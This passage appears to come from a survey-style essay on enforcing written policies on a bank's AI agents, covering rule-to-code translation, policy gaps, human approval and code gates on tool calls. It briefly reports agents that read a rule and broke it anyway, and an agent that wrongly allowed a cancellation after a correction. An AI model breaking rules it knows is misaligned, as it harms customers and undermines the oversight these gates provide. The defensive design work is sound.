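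Clearer wording accounted for nearly half of the gain in accuracy. Giving GPT-4.1 a more precise version of each rule alongside the original raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, and the full system reached 93.4%. A bank that keeps its rules in a searchable store could still benefit from rewriting them as explicit conditions.

### Errors in translation

When code enforces a rule, a mistake in translating the rule can affect every decision that applies it. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) uses a language model to translate written access rules into Rego, a language for policies that software can enforce. Of 485 access rules, the system accepted 389, and 371 of those compiled. For each policy, it then generated a test where access should be granted and a test where access should be denied. The policies passed 82.2% of the tests for granting access and 98.9% of the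 tests for denying it.

The high figure for denials is limited evidence that the generated policies are correct, because they deny by default and a policy that denied everything would pass every such test. Only 305 of the original 485 statements (63%) became code that passed its test for granting access. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to the tests rather than the policies, which is possible. But the system derives both from the same reading of the rule, so if it misreads "managers" as "all staff", the test will not catch the error. They plan to generate the two separately.

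The 96 rejected statements also matter because dropping a rule can give people access they shouldn't have. In a system that denies by default, this happens when the dropped rule is an exception to a broader permission, and probably nobody complains. If the dropped rule is a permission, someone can't do their job and will complain.

Kang and colleagues checked their generated airline checklist by hand. It stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, covered eight partially and omitted one, which forbids changing the cabin class after the passenger has flown part of the trip. It also listed three free bags for some passengers where the policy allows four. A second model had already reviewed the checklist without catching these errors.

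People can review the rules if the number is modest. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the enforceable parts of three customer-service policies with 45 rules for 43 tools. A model drafted the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and people corrected them. Two of the final rules are still stricter than the written policy. A proof can show that code satisfies a formal statement, but someone has to judge whether that statement means the same as the policy. The bank could test its gates against past cases that staff decided before anyone wrote the code, since those decisions don't depend on the translator's reading.

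### Gaps in the written policy

A perfect translation still enforces whatever the policy's author wrote, including the mistakes. *PolicyBank* describes three kinds of gap between a written policy and what the organisation wants:

- **Unclear scope.** An airline's policy gives refunds to insured passengers who cancel "given health or weather reasons", but the airline means these only as examples.
- **A missing exception.** A shop allows exchanges only for a different version of the product. It would also replace a broken item with an identical one, but the policy doesn't mention this.
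- **A false condition.** A policy offers compensation to passengers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight. The airline intends to compensate them whether or not they change anything.

On airline tasks built around such gaps, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time with the written policy, 74% with a memory that stored an interpretation of the policy and revised it after each correction, and 90% with clarifications written by people. The gaps come from places where a benchmark's answer key contradicted its policy. Others have treated these contradictions as errors in the answer key, so the "true" requirements are somewhat artificial, but the three kinds of gap are familiar from real policies.

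After one correction taught the agent that insurance covered more than health and weather, it allowed a voluntary cancellation it should have refused, and needed another correction. A bank shouldn't let such lessons change its gates directly. Instead, the agent can propose a clarification, and the policy's owner can decide whether to adopt it.

Writing the gate can expose gaps in the rule. A programmer who has to define "pending dispute" will ask whether a dispute over $3 counts, and whether a customer can withdraw a dispute, get the increase and file it again. A language model might answer these questions differently from one conversation to the next without anyone noticing.

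### Rules that resist coding

Reddy and colleagues limit their claims to rules that a program can decide from the proposed call and the current records. "Treat customers fairly" isn't one of them. Code can check some of its consequences, such as whether two customers in the same situation paid the same fee, but it can't determine whether an explanation was misleading or whether a grieving customer deserves an exception. If the bank replaced the rule with those checks, an agent could pass all of them and still treat someone unfairly.

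For these rules, code can at least determine who decides. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes policies that make an agent wait for someone's approval before it uses a sensitive tool. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a reviewer with too many requests, or too much to read for each, may approve them without real scrutiny. The bank should therefore require approval only for decisions that matter, such as refusing help to a customer in financial difficulty.

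Bandara, Gore and colleagues argue in *Think Before You Act* (2026) that governance belongs in the agent's own reasoning. They cite research finding that people follow rules they have internalised more reliably than rules enforced by others. In their design, the agent reviews the applicable rules before each important action and then proceeds, changes its plan or asks a person. This is a reasonable way to apply rules that need judgement, and their advice to state the reason for each rule seems sound.

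The paper is a weak argument against external checks. It acknowledges that language models don't internalise rules as people do, may reach different verdicts on the same case, and can be manipulated. Its evaluation uses four scenarios from a supply-chain system, too few to establish that self-governance is more reliable. HANDBOOK.md also recorded agents that read a rule, checked the facts and broke the rule anyway.

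### A mixed design

The bank can choose a place for each rule according to what the rule depends on and how much harm a violation would do.

| Rule | Main mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids an action, based on recorded facts | Code that guards the tool | No higher limit during a dispute |
| Applies to nearly every reply | System prompt | Show the currency next to every amount |
| Depends on what someone said | A model judge that code requires | The customer agreed to the terms |
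| Needs judgement in a serious case | Approval by a person | An exception for hardship |
| Everything else | Search | Which cards have no foreign fees |

Rules enforced in code should also stay in the rule store. An agent that finds the dispute policy early can tell the customer about it before starting an application, and the gate covers cases where the agent doesn't find it in time. The stored rule and the gate should be based on the same policy text, so that a change to the text triggers a review of the gate.

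The prompt needs to stay short, because irrelevant rules can make models less accurate. Bandara and colleagues limit it to rules for the agent's role and current workflow, plus temporary rules for events such as a supplier's failure. The software finds these rules by label, so the selection doesn't depend on how a request is worded. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* adds guidance to a tool's description, which also avoids search. The bank could use this for advice that code can't check but that matters whenever the agent considers a particular tool.

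Some designers give code control of the whole procedure. In *STAGE* (2026), a program follows the policy's steps and calls the model only for limited tasks within them. This suits fixed procedures such as processing a dispute. It is riskier for open conversations, as Lim and colleagues found when they tested a state machine, so it seems sensible to start with checks on the tools that move money or change accounts.

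Gates miss two kinds of violation because neither involves a tool call. The agent can break a rule by what it says, as Air Canada's chatbot did, or by failing to act, such as never offering a customer compensation that the bank owes. The refund experiment suggests a partial remedy for failures to act, which is to make the duty a condition of a later action. The bank could block the agent from closing a case until it has recorded the offer, or have ordinary software pay the compensation automatically.

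Gates also produce a useful record of the agent's attempts to do something forbidden. For each correct rejection, the log shows whether the relevant policy was in the agent's context. If the policy was missing, the bank should improve its search or move the rule into the prompt. Otherwise, the agent had the policy and failed to follow it.
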